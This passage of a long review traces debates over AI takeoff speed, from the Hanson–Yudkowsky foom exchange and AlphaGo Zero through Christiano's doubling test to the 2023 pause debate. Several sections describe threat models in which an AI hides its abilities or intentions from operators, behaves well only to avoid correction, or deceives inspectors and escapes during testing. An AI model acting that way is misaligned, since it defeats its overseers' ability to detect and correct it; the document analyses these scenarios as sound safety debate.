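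Hanson came closest to stating this on 1 December, nearly three weeks into the debate, in a post about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from creating Eurisko that researchers overrated architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and pointed out that, if true, it made foom less likely. In a 2010 post, also in the book, he compared minds to cities. He wrote that New York works well because people got a vast number of details right, and that nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city that suddenly outclasses all the others.

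Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing all its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer would play as well as before, but Cyc would have little left beyond some simple mathematics. He added that chimpanzees have brains much more sophisticated than Cyc, yet you can't explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. He took this as evidence that architecture has to come first. Hanson answered that random words would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, and that nobody yet knew which weak abilities would lead to stronger ones.

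Hanson and Yudkowsky identified the crux but had no agreed way to test it. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had used for decades to study many kinds of growth, and thought Yudkowsky's were private and untested. Yudkowsky thought economics had little to offer on what happens when the mind itself changes. The format also made the dispute harder to resolve, because Yudkowsky wanted to establish his premises one at a time, while Hanson kept asking for the main argument to see which premises mattered. Both knew Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Yudkowsky suggested that such disagreements persist because one person finds the other's claim incredible or doubts the other's rationality.

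### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind gave the debate a more concrete example. Its Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten top human players after training partly on expert games. A new version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat its predecessor 100–0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

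In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero's results favoured his side. The program played better after DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that players had accumulated over centuries. Its design was also simpler, and one laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from a wider industry. In about two years, computers had gone from never seriously threatening professionals to far surpassing them, without the kind of self-improvement he had described in 2008. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, but noted that humans had needed centuries to learn the same game.

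Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and powerful tool, like the methods computer scientists had already found for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He said people still solved most problems by combining such tools in complicated ways. He argued that design matters a lot in a simple tool but much less in a broad system with countless details. He was comparing one AI's abilities with the whole world's, across roughly the range of tasks in the economy. On that scale, he thought progress had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

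Both had a point. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that a learning method can replace human expertise where a system can practice easily and the rules define success. It was much weaker evidence about medicine or management, where neither is true. A better test, which a commenter on the exchange suggested, was whether AI systems would keep becoming more capable over the long run without becoming more complex.

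### The two pictures in 2026

Large language models have passed much of that test. A single model can write software, translate and prove theorems, and its developers did not build a separate module for each job. Yudkowsky was right that a general learning method could matter more than hand-built expertise, and he later said that AI had generalised faster and earlier than even he had argued in 2008. Hanson had written that if knowledge was as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge. They did not import it because their models could learn from ordinary text.

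But that text contains much of what people have written down, so the success of language models partly supports Hanson's view that an AI needs a great deal of accumulated content. It also shows that the two men had posed too sharp a choice, since a fairly simple method worked well when developers gave it vast amounts of content and computing power. Yudkowsky had suspected that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. Companies have instead needed huge data centres, and investors, chip makers and paying customers to support them, which is much closer to Hanson's interdependent economy than to a small team working alone.

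The industry differs somewhat from both pictures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough to overtake one another, and developers of open-weight models follow some months behind, so innovations have leaked much as Hanson expected. But only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and they keep some of their strongest models and methods private. This makes the industry far more concentrated than the broad economy of specialists Hanson had in mind.

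The close race has not refuted Yudkowsky's central mechanism either. He expected one project to pull away after AI became good enough to drive its own improvement, and AI systems have only recently begun to do a substantial share of AI research. As that share grows, the gap between the leading company and its rivals should stay at a few months if ideas continue to leak, but widen if improvements compound inside one company. A widening gap would not be conclusive evidence of compounding, since a company could also pull ahead by buying more chips.

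## Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual or abrupt takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on a measurement that would show which of them was right. Paul Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed one ten years later. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would transform the world economy for several years before anyone built a system far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look fairly ordinary until very near the end. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in long typed conversations in autumn 2021, which they later published.

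### The doubling test

Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little under 25 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be the fastest economic growth in history.

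The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any explosion would pass, because a one-year doubling usually sits inside a four-year period in which output has also doubled. Here are two invented paths to the same explosive year:

| Year | Growth on a gradual path | Growth on an abrupt path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 15% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 4% |
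| 4 | 33% | 5% |
| Years 1–4 together | 105% | 16% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Only the gradual path passes Christiano's test. The table also shows why he said that a slower takeoff means faster progress. In year 4, just before the explosion, AI has already doubled the economy on the gradual path but has barely affected it on the abrupt one. Governments and companies on the gradual path would be dealing with enormous changes before the most dangerous systems existed.

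Yudkowsky thought this framing was misleading. In the comments published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than he did, counting from 2021. The effects come "earlier" only if you count back from the arrival of superintelligence, and the two sides disagreed about that date too. He also rejected Christiano's description of a fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% to 3,000% a year. He expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI killed everyone.

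Tom Davidson later modelled the kind of takeoff Christiano had in mind, and Scott Alexander reviewed the model in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow less than a year later. Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is likely to be fatal even though the slope is continuous.

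### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument was about incentives. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people want it and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first and make money from it. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect enormous profits for those six months.

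Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before an AI is great at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it. In 2021 he gave Yudkowsky an example in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would occur within a year of the first. Christiano therefore accepted that progress could run away, but he expected AI research to speed up visibly first.

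Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra came closest to isolating the disagreement when they discussed how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. Christiano thought this time would fall smoothly, perhaps halving each year. At that rate, about 13 years would separate an AI that needed two years from one that needed two hours, so the slower one would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come years earlier. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about how long the first AI able to do this at all would need. When that AI arrives, the time needed drops from infinity to some finite number, which Yudkowsky expected to be small and Christiano expected to be large. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

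Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Thresholds and neglected ideas

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. He asked which cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly under power at all, let alone 80% as fast as the Flyer. He also returned to his 2008 example of a uranium pile, which was almost critical only an hour before it became critical.

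Yudkowsky's most distinctive example was about deception. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what its actions mean. It will do nothing, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything has no such reason to wait, so a small increase in ability causes a sudden change in behaviour. Such deception would also distort Christiano's economic test, since an AI that is hiding its abilities doesn't put them to profitable use.

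Yudkowsky's second objection was that the right people may not be trying. Christiano's argument assumes that investors will recognise the path to powerful AI and crowd onto it early. Yudkowsky thought technology often advanced through what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, meaning things that somebody could find out but hardly anyone believes. Large sums might go into AI in general while one team spent $1 billion on the crucial approach before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He thought AlphaGo was an example, because companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's chips was building a similar system.

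Christiano answered that neglected ideas rarely have huge effects straight away. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered to the economy, and by then a whole industry was working on aircraft. He thought AI would develop like computers, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing, and that Yudkowsky was treating it like the atomic bomb. He thought even the bomb was not a very good example for Yudkowsky, because it took years, tens of billions of dollars and a country that already accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

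Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on the crux of this part of their dispute. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on the assumption that the research leading to world-changing AI would be mainstream rather than obscure. Christiano said it definitely depended on something like that. He expected the relevant research to be much more crowded than language modelling was in 2021, and said that a big AI application arising from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

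### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the human brain. Chimpanzees share most of human biology, but they haven't made even a tenth of the progress needed to reach the Moon. Natural selection apparently made only a modest number of changes to an ape to produce humans, who can do the physics, metallurgy and other work needed to build a nuclear plant, although their ancestors never faced those problems.

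Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology. Their survival depended on other things, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their products useful, and will adopt such improvements as soon as they find them. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, its sales jump from nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

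This is a good reason not to extrapolate directly from apes to AI, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's point, which was about what kinds of mind are possible. Whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a fairly small change to a brain can bring very broad abilities. The question is whether AI developers will first find weaker but still profitable forms of generality, and the chimpanzee comparison cannot settle that.

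They then argued about what had changed. Christiano guessed that it was mostly a larger brain with more neurons, along with other changes of a kind already under way in primates. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. If more of the same were enough, he argued, becoming intelligent would have placed a much smaller relative burden on an elephant than on an ape. He thought elephants presumably lacked the right algorithms. Christiano replied that large animals need large brains to run their bodies, and that brain size had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, which suggested that the important innovations came long before humans.

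Neither man had the biological evidence to settle this question, but the answer mattered to their argument about AI. Yudkowsky said that intelligence would be less frightening if hominids had simply added more of the same and got predictably more in return. He also said it would count in his favour if systems like the language model GPT-3 stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, which could be observed in advance.

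### An economy that turns AI away

Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt the four-year doubling, which would apply even if AI improved smoothly. He thought governments and large organisations would keep most of the benefits of weaker AI out of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is worth almost nothing on ordinary roads. It might work well in a new city built around it, but nobody would be allowed to build one. An AI powerful enough to overthrow governments would not need approval. He therefore expected total output to show little effect from AI until after the point of no return.

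Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They expected explosive growth to start in chips, data centres, factories, power equipment and research, which regulators control less tightly than housing and medicine. Christiano expected companies making and researching hardware and software to account for 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky conceded that chip production with AI at every stage would be a more important part of a takeoff than he usually imagined. But he noted that if computing made up 2.5% of the economy and quadrupled, total output would rise by less than 10%. The growth in computing could be enough to drive an explosion in AI, while the rise in total output would fall far short of Christiano's test.

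This makes world output a poor way to decide between the two views. A four-year doubling would strongly support Christiano. The lack of one would support Yudkowsky only after a much more abrupt change had happened, because until then it could also mean that takeoff had not started.

### Go, chess and Atari

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned most often to the example of DeepMind's Go programs. Yudkowsky thought that people who shared Christiano's outlook should have found AlphaGo surprising. Christiano tried to measure how surprising it was. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year from 1980 to 2015. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs from four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computing power. On that measure, AlphaGo was close to the trend.

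Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about five years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from game results. DeepMind rated the program about 3,200 points above a leading program from 2012, and past progress had been about 200 points a year, so Go programs had made 16 years' progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and some inflation in the ratings, his best guess was that AlphaGo Zero was ten years ahead. He still thought this fitted his view, because he expected jumps in fields with little investment, and hardly anyone had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it.

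Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano was choosing a measure with hindsight. He did not remember anyone in AI announcing a year beforehand that programs were about to overtake professionals. But his own record was no better, since he had not disagreed with the experienced forecasters who gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol. The episode is good evidence that a well-funded team can leap ahead in a neglected field. It is much weaker evidence about a field in which everyone is already spending heavily, which was the case they disagreed about.

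Christiano offered chess as the contrast, because people had worked on chess programs steadily for decades and had kept yearly records of their strength. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would steepen at Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and again at DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion about it. He did predict that AI would take less and less time to go from barely competent to superhuman, as it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected most such transitions to take years rather than decades, so the prediction hardly distinguished their views.

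In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a better case in EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. An outside estimate suggested that MuZero, the DeepMind program it built on, would have needed about four times as much experience to do as well. Yudkowsky considered this line of research the closest thing to general AI at the time, and said the result, if correct, falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the day.

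From the earlier record, Christiano estimated that methods on this benchmark had become perhaps four times as efficient in one year and twice as efficient in the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain very surprising. MuZero had not been the best program at learning from so little play. The new program combined MuZero's planning method with a better way of predicting the game, which a smaller academic group had already developed. Learning Atari in two hours also had almost no commercial value, so few people had been working on it.

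Yudkowsky pointed out that if jumps in unprofitable fields don't count against Christiano, smooth progress in those fields shouldn't count for him either. Christiano responded by offering to bet on almost any question about AI that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky struggled to choose one because he also mostly expected existing trends to continue in the near future. They eventually bet on how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

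### Correcting mistakes or getting it right first time

The dispute matters in practice because it affects how much people can learn from weaker systems. If Christiano is right, researchers will spend years with AI that is clearly powerful but not yet able to overpower everyone. They can see how it fails, try remedies and check whether those keep working as the systems improve. Governments will also have obvious reasons to act. Alexander concluded that the slower the takeoff you expect, the more you should work on steering government and corporate policy, and the less on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

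Yudkowsky thinks the safety method has to work on the first critical try. In his scenario, an early system learns to avoid doing things its operators would dislike, and the operators take this as a sign of success. They then use the method on a system that can deceive them completely, and if it fails, they have no second attempt. He already wanted the theory finished first for this reason in 2008.

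Yudkowsky also doubted that warnings would help. Christiano had written that people would probably be "freaking out" before the most powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when governments let drug regulators work at their usual pace and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. He thought it was wishful to expect a crisis to make politicians adopt the policies that AI safety researchers favour.

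Both men were worried whether takeoff was fast or slow. Christiano said the danger from misaligned AI was almost independent of takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff made advance preparation more useful. Yudkowsky thought that everyone would probably die even if the economy doubled first. A gradual takeoff also has its own dangers, since many powerful systems might compete and nobody could stop all of them. Christiano thought there was a one-in-three chance of an abrupt takeoff, which was high enough to justify much of the preparation that Yudkowsky wanted.

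### The evidence to late 2026

AI's general abilities have risen fairly smoothly. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. At that rate, it would have reached about seven hours by late 2026. Models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, so progress has matched or exceeded the trend.

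This fits Christiano's picture well, but Yudkowsky's view predicted it too, since he had said that he would not bet against a trend with two years of data behind it. The methods behind the progress are a little more informative. Yudkowsky expected that language models would need a major change in architecture before they seemed to understand what was going on, while Christiano expected that larger models and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. The methods used through 2025 were closer to what Christiano expected. The leading models kept the basic transformer design of GPT-3, and the main change was that companies also trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems.

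Christiano has also proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for world output to double. In 2023, in *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, he suggested looking at the yearly revenue of large, general AI systems, which on his view should reach tens of trillions of dollars before growth becomes explosive. He represented the fast-takeoff view as a guess that revenue would stop somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. He thought revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which would rule out the first two steps and with them a third of the fast-takeoff view's probability. The odds should then move towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

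Revenue has grown at least as fast as he expected. He thought it was on track for $10 billion within two or three years. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue alone had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Christiano's formula gives a factor of about 2.2 for $20 billion.

But the formula depends on what he assumed his opponents believed. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that he had never made that guess. He didn't think language models were an early form of the AI that would take off, so he saw their revenue as no evidence about takeoff. He added that translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, so anybody could have predicted that ordinary AI would earn $1 billion. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff is also predicting that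 ordinary AI won't transform the world first, and should say where its growth will stop. Both points seem right. Revenue in the tens of billions of dollars is compatible with either view, but trillions would be much harder for Byrnes to explain.

Christiano gave figures for the growth of coding tools, and Yudkowsky declined to. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's first coding model, would quickly reach some income below $10 million a year and then roughly double it annually, which would have meant up to about $160 million by 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion a year six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that he would not be surprised by stagnation or by a sudden leap, and that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as a coding tool. Christiano was right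 that coding assistants would become very valuable before the end, but their income grew much faster than the smooth doubling he had suggested.

Spending on AI supports Christiano's view more clearly. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that once particular AI projects passed $50 billion, the world would start to look a little more like Christiano's picture than his own. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Much of that capacity will serve customers rather than train a single model, and the partners may not spend the full amount. Still, investors have put money into AI on a scale that Christiano predicted and Yudkowsky only considered possible.

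The effect of AI on AI research is harder to measure. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Writing most of the code also doesn't meet the condition Christiano set in 2021, that the entire field should advance twice as fast after allowing for every bottleneck. One bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments, which more code doesn't increase.

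One of Christiano's predictions now looks doubtful. Before a four-year doubling of world output, he did not expect to see automated researchers that could carry out the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. AI agents can now plan, program and run many experiments of that kind, but world output grew by only about 3% in 2025, and AI has had no obvious effect on the total. Christiano said such advances might appear at the start of the four years, so his prediction could still prove correct, but growth would have to accelerate very soon.

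The same gap appears in Christiano's list of what would make him think Yudkowsky was right, which included AI that looked very capable but added little value. AI systems have begun to settle famous open problems in mathematics, with little visible effect on total economic output. But he also listed low growth of the AI industry, and that has not happened. The evidence suggests that AI's intellectual ability can grow much faster than its effect on the economy, as Yudkowsky argued. It doesn't show that regulation is the reason, because companies also take time to reorganise their work, and a proof in topology has no direct commercial value.

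The evidence on competition is mixed too. Christiano thought that heavy investment would make it hard for any one company to pull ahead. The leading AI developers are still close together, which is consistent with both views. His prediction that rivals would erode Nvidia's high chip prices has held up less well. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 65% in its 2022 financial year and about 75% in 2025. Nvidia has kept a large advantage even though everybody can see its profits, which is some evidence against the idea that money quickly closes such gaps.

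If the shortest forecasts are right, the doubling test will soon become more informative. For output to double within 2031 after a four-year doubling, the four years would have to begin by the start of 2027, and growth would have to average 19% a year over that period, up from about 3%. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy by 2031 therefore has to expect either a sharp acceleration almost immediately or a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition. If powerful AI takes until the 2040s, there is still time for the slow takeoff he described.

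## The 2023 debate over pausing AI development

Christiano expected researchers to learn safety by correcting the mistakes of weaker systems, while Yudkowsky thought they would have to get it right on the first try. Their disagreement became practical in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and people worried about AI began calling for a halt. A halt would slow safety research if stronger models teach researchers how to make AI safe, but carrying on would be far worse if the first serious mistake kills everyone.

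### Six months or no end date

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. Other AI research could continue. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

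The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers would set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm caused by AI and fund more safety research. The signatories' fears ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation, but they did not explain how any of these would come about.

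Yudkowsky refused to sign the open letter, although he thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

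Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the biggest computing clusters, track every GPU (the type of chip used to train AI) and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even if that country had nuclear weapons and might retaliate. He later added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that he didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

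These proposals suit different scenarios. A six-month pause makes sense if the main danger is that companies are rushing, and if experts already know enough to write rules that would make the next models safe. Yudkowsky thought the necessary science didn't exist and that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. The letter's standard, safety beyond a reasonable doubt, could also require a pause much longer than six months. If nobody can show that a powerful model meets that standard, waiting until somebody can might take decades. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so people who expected pauses of very different lengths could sign it.

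No leading company paused. The organisers of a debate later that year couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

### Kinds of pause

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI development. It took place on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Scott Alexander summarised it in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Nearly all the participants thought AI might cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible, whether it would help and what "pause" meant. They roughly agreed on how a successful pause would work. Governments would ban frontier models but allow smaller ones, monitor advanced chips at home and refuse to export those chips to countries that didn't take part.

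Alexander sorted the participants' positions into five groups. The table shows how they differ.

| Position | Start | End | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Now | After six months or another fixed term | Whatever safety work and political preparation people can manage |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Just before less careful rivals catch up | Safety experiments on the most capable models |
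| Regulatory pause | As soon as governments can arrange it | When a regulator is ready to judge new models | Setting up the regulator |
| Total stop | Now | No set date | Solving alignment, or staying alive if nobody can |
| No pause | – | – | Safety research continues alongside stronger models |

Suppose Western companies are about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. In a surgical pause, the companies would stop development for slightly less than two years, so researchers would have the best possible models to study and the West would keep its lead. A leading company could do this alone. But people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how far behind their rivals are.

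An anonymous researcher at a major AI company proposed using tests to decide when to pause. For example, a company might have to stop once its model could reliably do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and running without human help. Responsible scaling policies, which companies began to publish at about this time, used a similar idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also thought the answer depended on timing. He said in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 but that slowing down had since come to make sense.

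David Manheim, of the research group ALTER, preferred a regulatory pause. He wanted countries to start monitoring AI immediately and to pass laws that, from 2025, would ban new models larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed them. Alexander expected such a regulator to be too strict. He compared it to the FDA, which keeps most bad drugs off the market but approves good ones so slowly that many people die waiting. He thought such strictness might be acceptable if AI could destroy the world. But a regulator offers much less protection if an AI can deceive inspectors or escape during testing. People who expected AI to be able to do this tended to favour a total stop.

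### Belrose's case against pausing

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, made the most detailed case against a pause. Her post drew 167 comments, more than any other post listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*.

Like Christiano, Belrose expected researchers to make AI safe by trial and error. A ban on models beyond GPT-4 would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on models that, in her view, already behaved well. She compared this to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and relied mostly on theory, much of which she thought had misled the field.

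She also thought trial and error should work unusually well on AI, because developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. She argued that if a network were secretly planning murder, training would almost certainly weaken the plan, because training favours the simplest network that performs well and the plan would not improve performance.

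Several commenters, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, replied that a model might behave well only to please its overseers, as in Cotra's scenario. This is a serious problem for Belrose's argument about murder plots, because a model that behaves well to avoid correction gets the same score as one that means well. Training would remove such a plot only if honest networks were reliably simpler, which she did not show.

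Other commenters questioned Belrose's account of the history of alignment research. Daniel Filan pointed out that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which she considered badly out of date, had discussed machines that learn human values. Another noted that the failure of MIRI's theoretical research, which Belrose had cited, would also be expected if alignment were extremely hard.

Belrose next argued that a pause could cause a fast takeoff, which would make trial and error impossible. She expected takeoff to be gradual by default, and thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs. Under most pause proposals, training would be restricted but companies could keep designing better chips. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause and 256 times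 as great after twenty years. Belrose thought this compute overhang would speed up AI progress even if governments lifted the pause gradually.

Manheim agreed that a temporary pause followed by a return to business as usual would be dangerous, but said that nobody was proposing one. He wanted restrictions to remain until safety experts agreed to relax them for particular kinds of system. Zach Stein-Perlman, of AI Impacts, worried that the United States might plan a long pause but abandon it because China was catching up, which would release the overhang after all.

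Belrose also expected AI research to move to less careful countries, because a realistic ban would cover only some countries. The least cautious researchers would join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely. Secret laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and governments outside the ban would see a chance to get ahead. Countries that had paused might eventually be tempted to attack those that hadn't.

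Gerald Monroe, a commenter, thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that countries would not give up a technology as powerful as AI. Manheim replied that treaties had limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the world had also banned human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These precedents are imperfect, since manufacturers could replace CFCs and cloning offers no obvious military advantage. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had thought, but not that it was nearly impossible. Alexander argued that countries could at least negotiate a treaty and refuse to sign unless enough rivals joined.

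How much displacement matters depends on the threat model. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, argued from the premise that smarter-than-human AI built in the near future would almost certainly kill everyone, no matter who built it. On that premise, letting a careless laboratory take the lead matters little, except that it might build the AI sooner. It matters much more if a careful laboratory would probably have built the AI safely.

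Belrose opposed even a worldwide ban because she feared that the government needed to enforce it would become a permanent tyranny. In the comments, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global pause worked, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. Even with the figures most favourable to a pause (30% and 2%), a pause that removed all the alignment risk would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than a fifteenth as bad as extinction. But Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. With that figure in place of 2%, a pause would be worthwhile as long as tyranny were less than two-thirds as bad as extinction.

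Manheim objected that Belrose hadn't specified what sort of pause she meant when she estimated the risk of tyranny, since a new world body with its own army would be much more dangerous than an ordinary treaty with inspectors. Alexander thought people were unlikely to accept either a world dictatorship or controls on their home computers for the sake of a pause, so the treaty would fail. Belrose's argument allowed for either failure or tyranny, because she thought a global pause probably wouldn't happen and would do more harm than good if it did.

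### A pause that nobody can end

Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, worried that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but other temporary bans have lasted. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

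Barnett thought an AI pause would be especially hard to end. If regulators require proof that a model is safe, developers have to show that it isn't hiding its intentions, and he doubted they could do that within decades. The overhang also grows the longer a pause lasts, so governments that foresee a dangerous jump in capabilities when the pause ends have a reason to keep extending it.

At the same time, the ban would become harder to enforce. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given standard in image recognition was halving about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could achieve the same result ten years later with about a ten-thousandth as much. Yudkowsky's falling limit was meant to deal with this, but it would eventually apply to small, widely available computers. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly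 require a global police state, which would have to stop researchers from sharing new algorithms as well as from training models.

The anonymous researcher replied that governments could ban research into better chips and algorithms, which would be easier than monitoring everyone's computer. Alexander thought Barnett underestimated how much governments could prevent by making an activity annoying. He cited California, which had nearly banned building houses without becoming a police state. Barnett answered that houses built elsewhere don't undermine a local housing ban, but an AI trained in Switzerland could defeat a ban in the United States. Alexander guessed that even drastic restrictions on computing power would delay transformative AI only from about 2040 to 2070.

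Some supporters wanted the long pause that Barnett feared. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, complained that Alexander had treated continued AI development as the default. She wanted a pause to give alignment research and regulation time to succeed, or at least to keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible.

### Disagreements about words and about the future

Manheim said he was most surprised by how misleading the debate's terms had been, because many opponents were attacking policies that supporters didn't want. He accused Belrose, for example, of arguing against a straw man, a temporary pause in a few countries, when he wanted national monitoring followed by permanent international rules. She replied that she understood his plan but didn't believe the international agreement would ever happen, so countries that followed it would end up with a partial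 pause or none. Their remaining disagreement was about what governments would do, rather than the meaning of "pause".

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a similar worry in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He argued that developers were far from ready for dangerous models, but that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while others continued, or governments might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more hardware.

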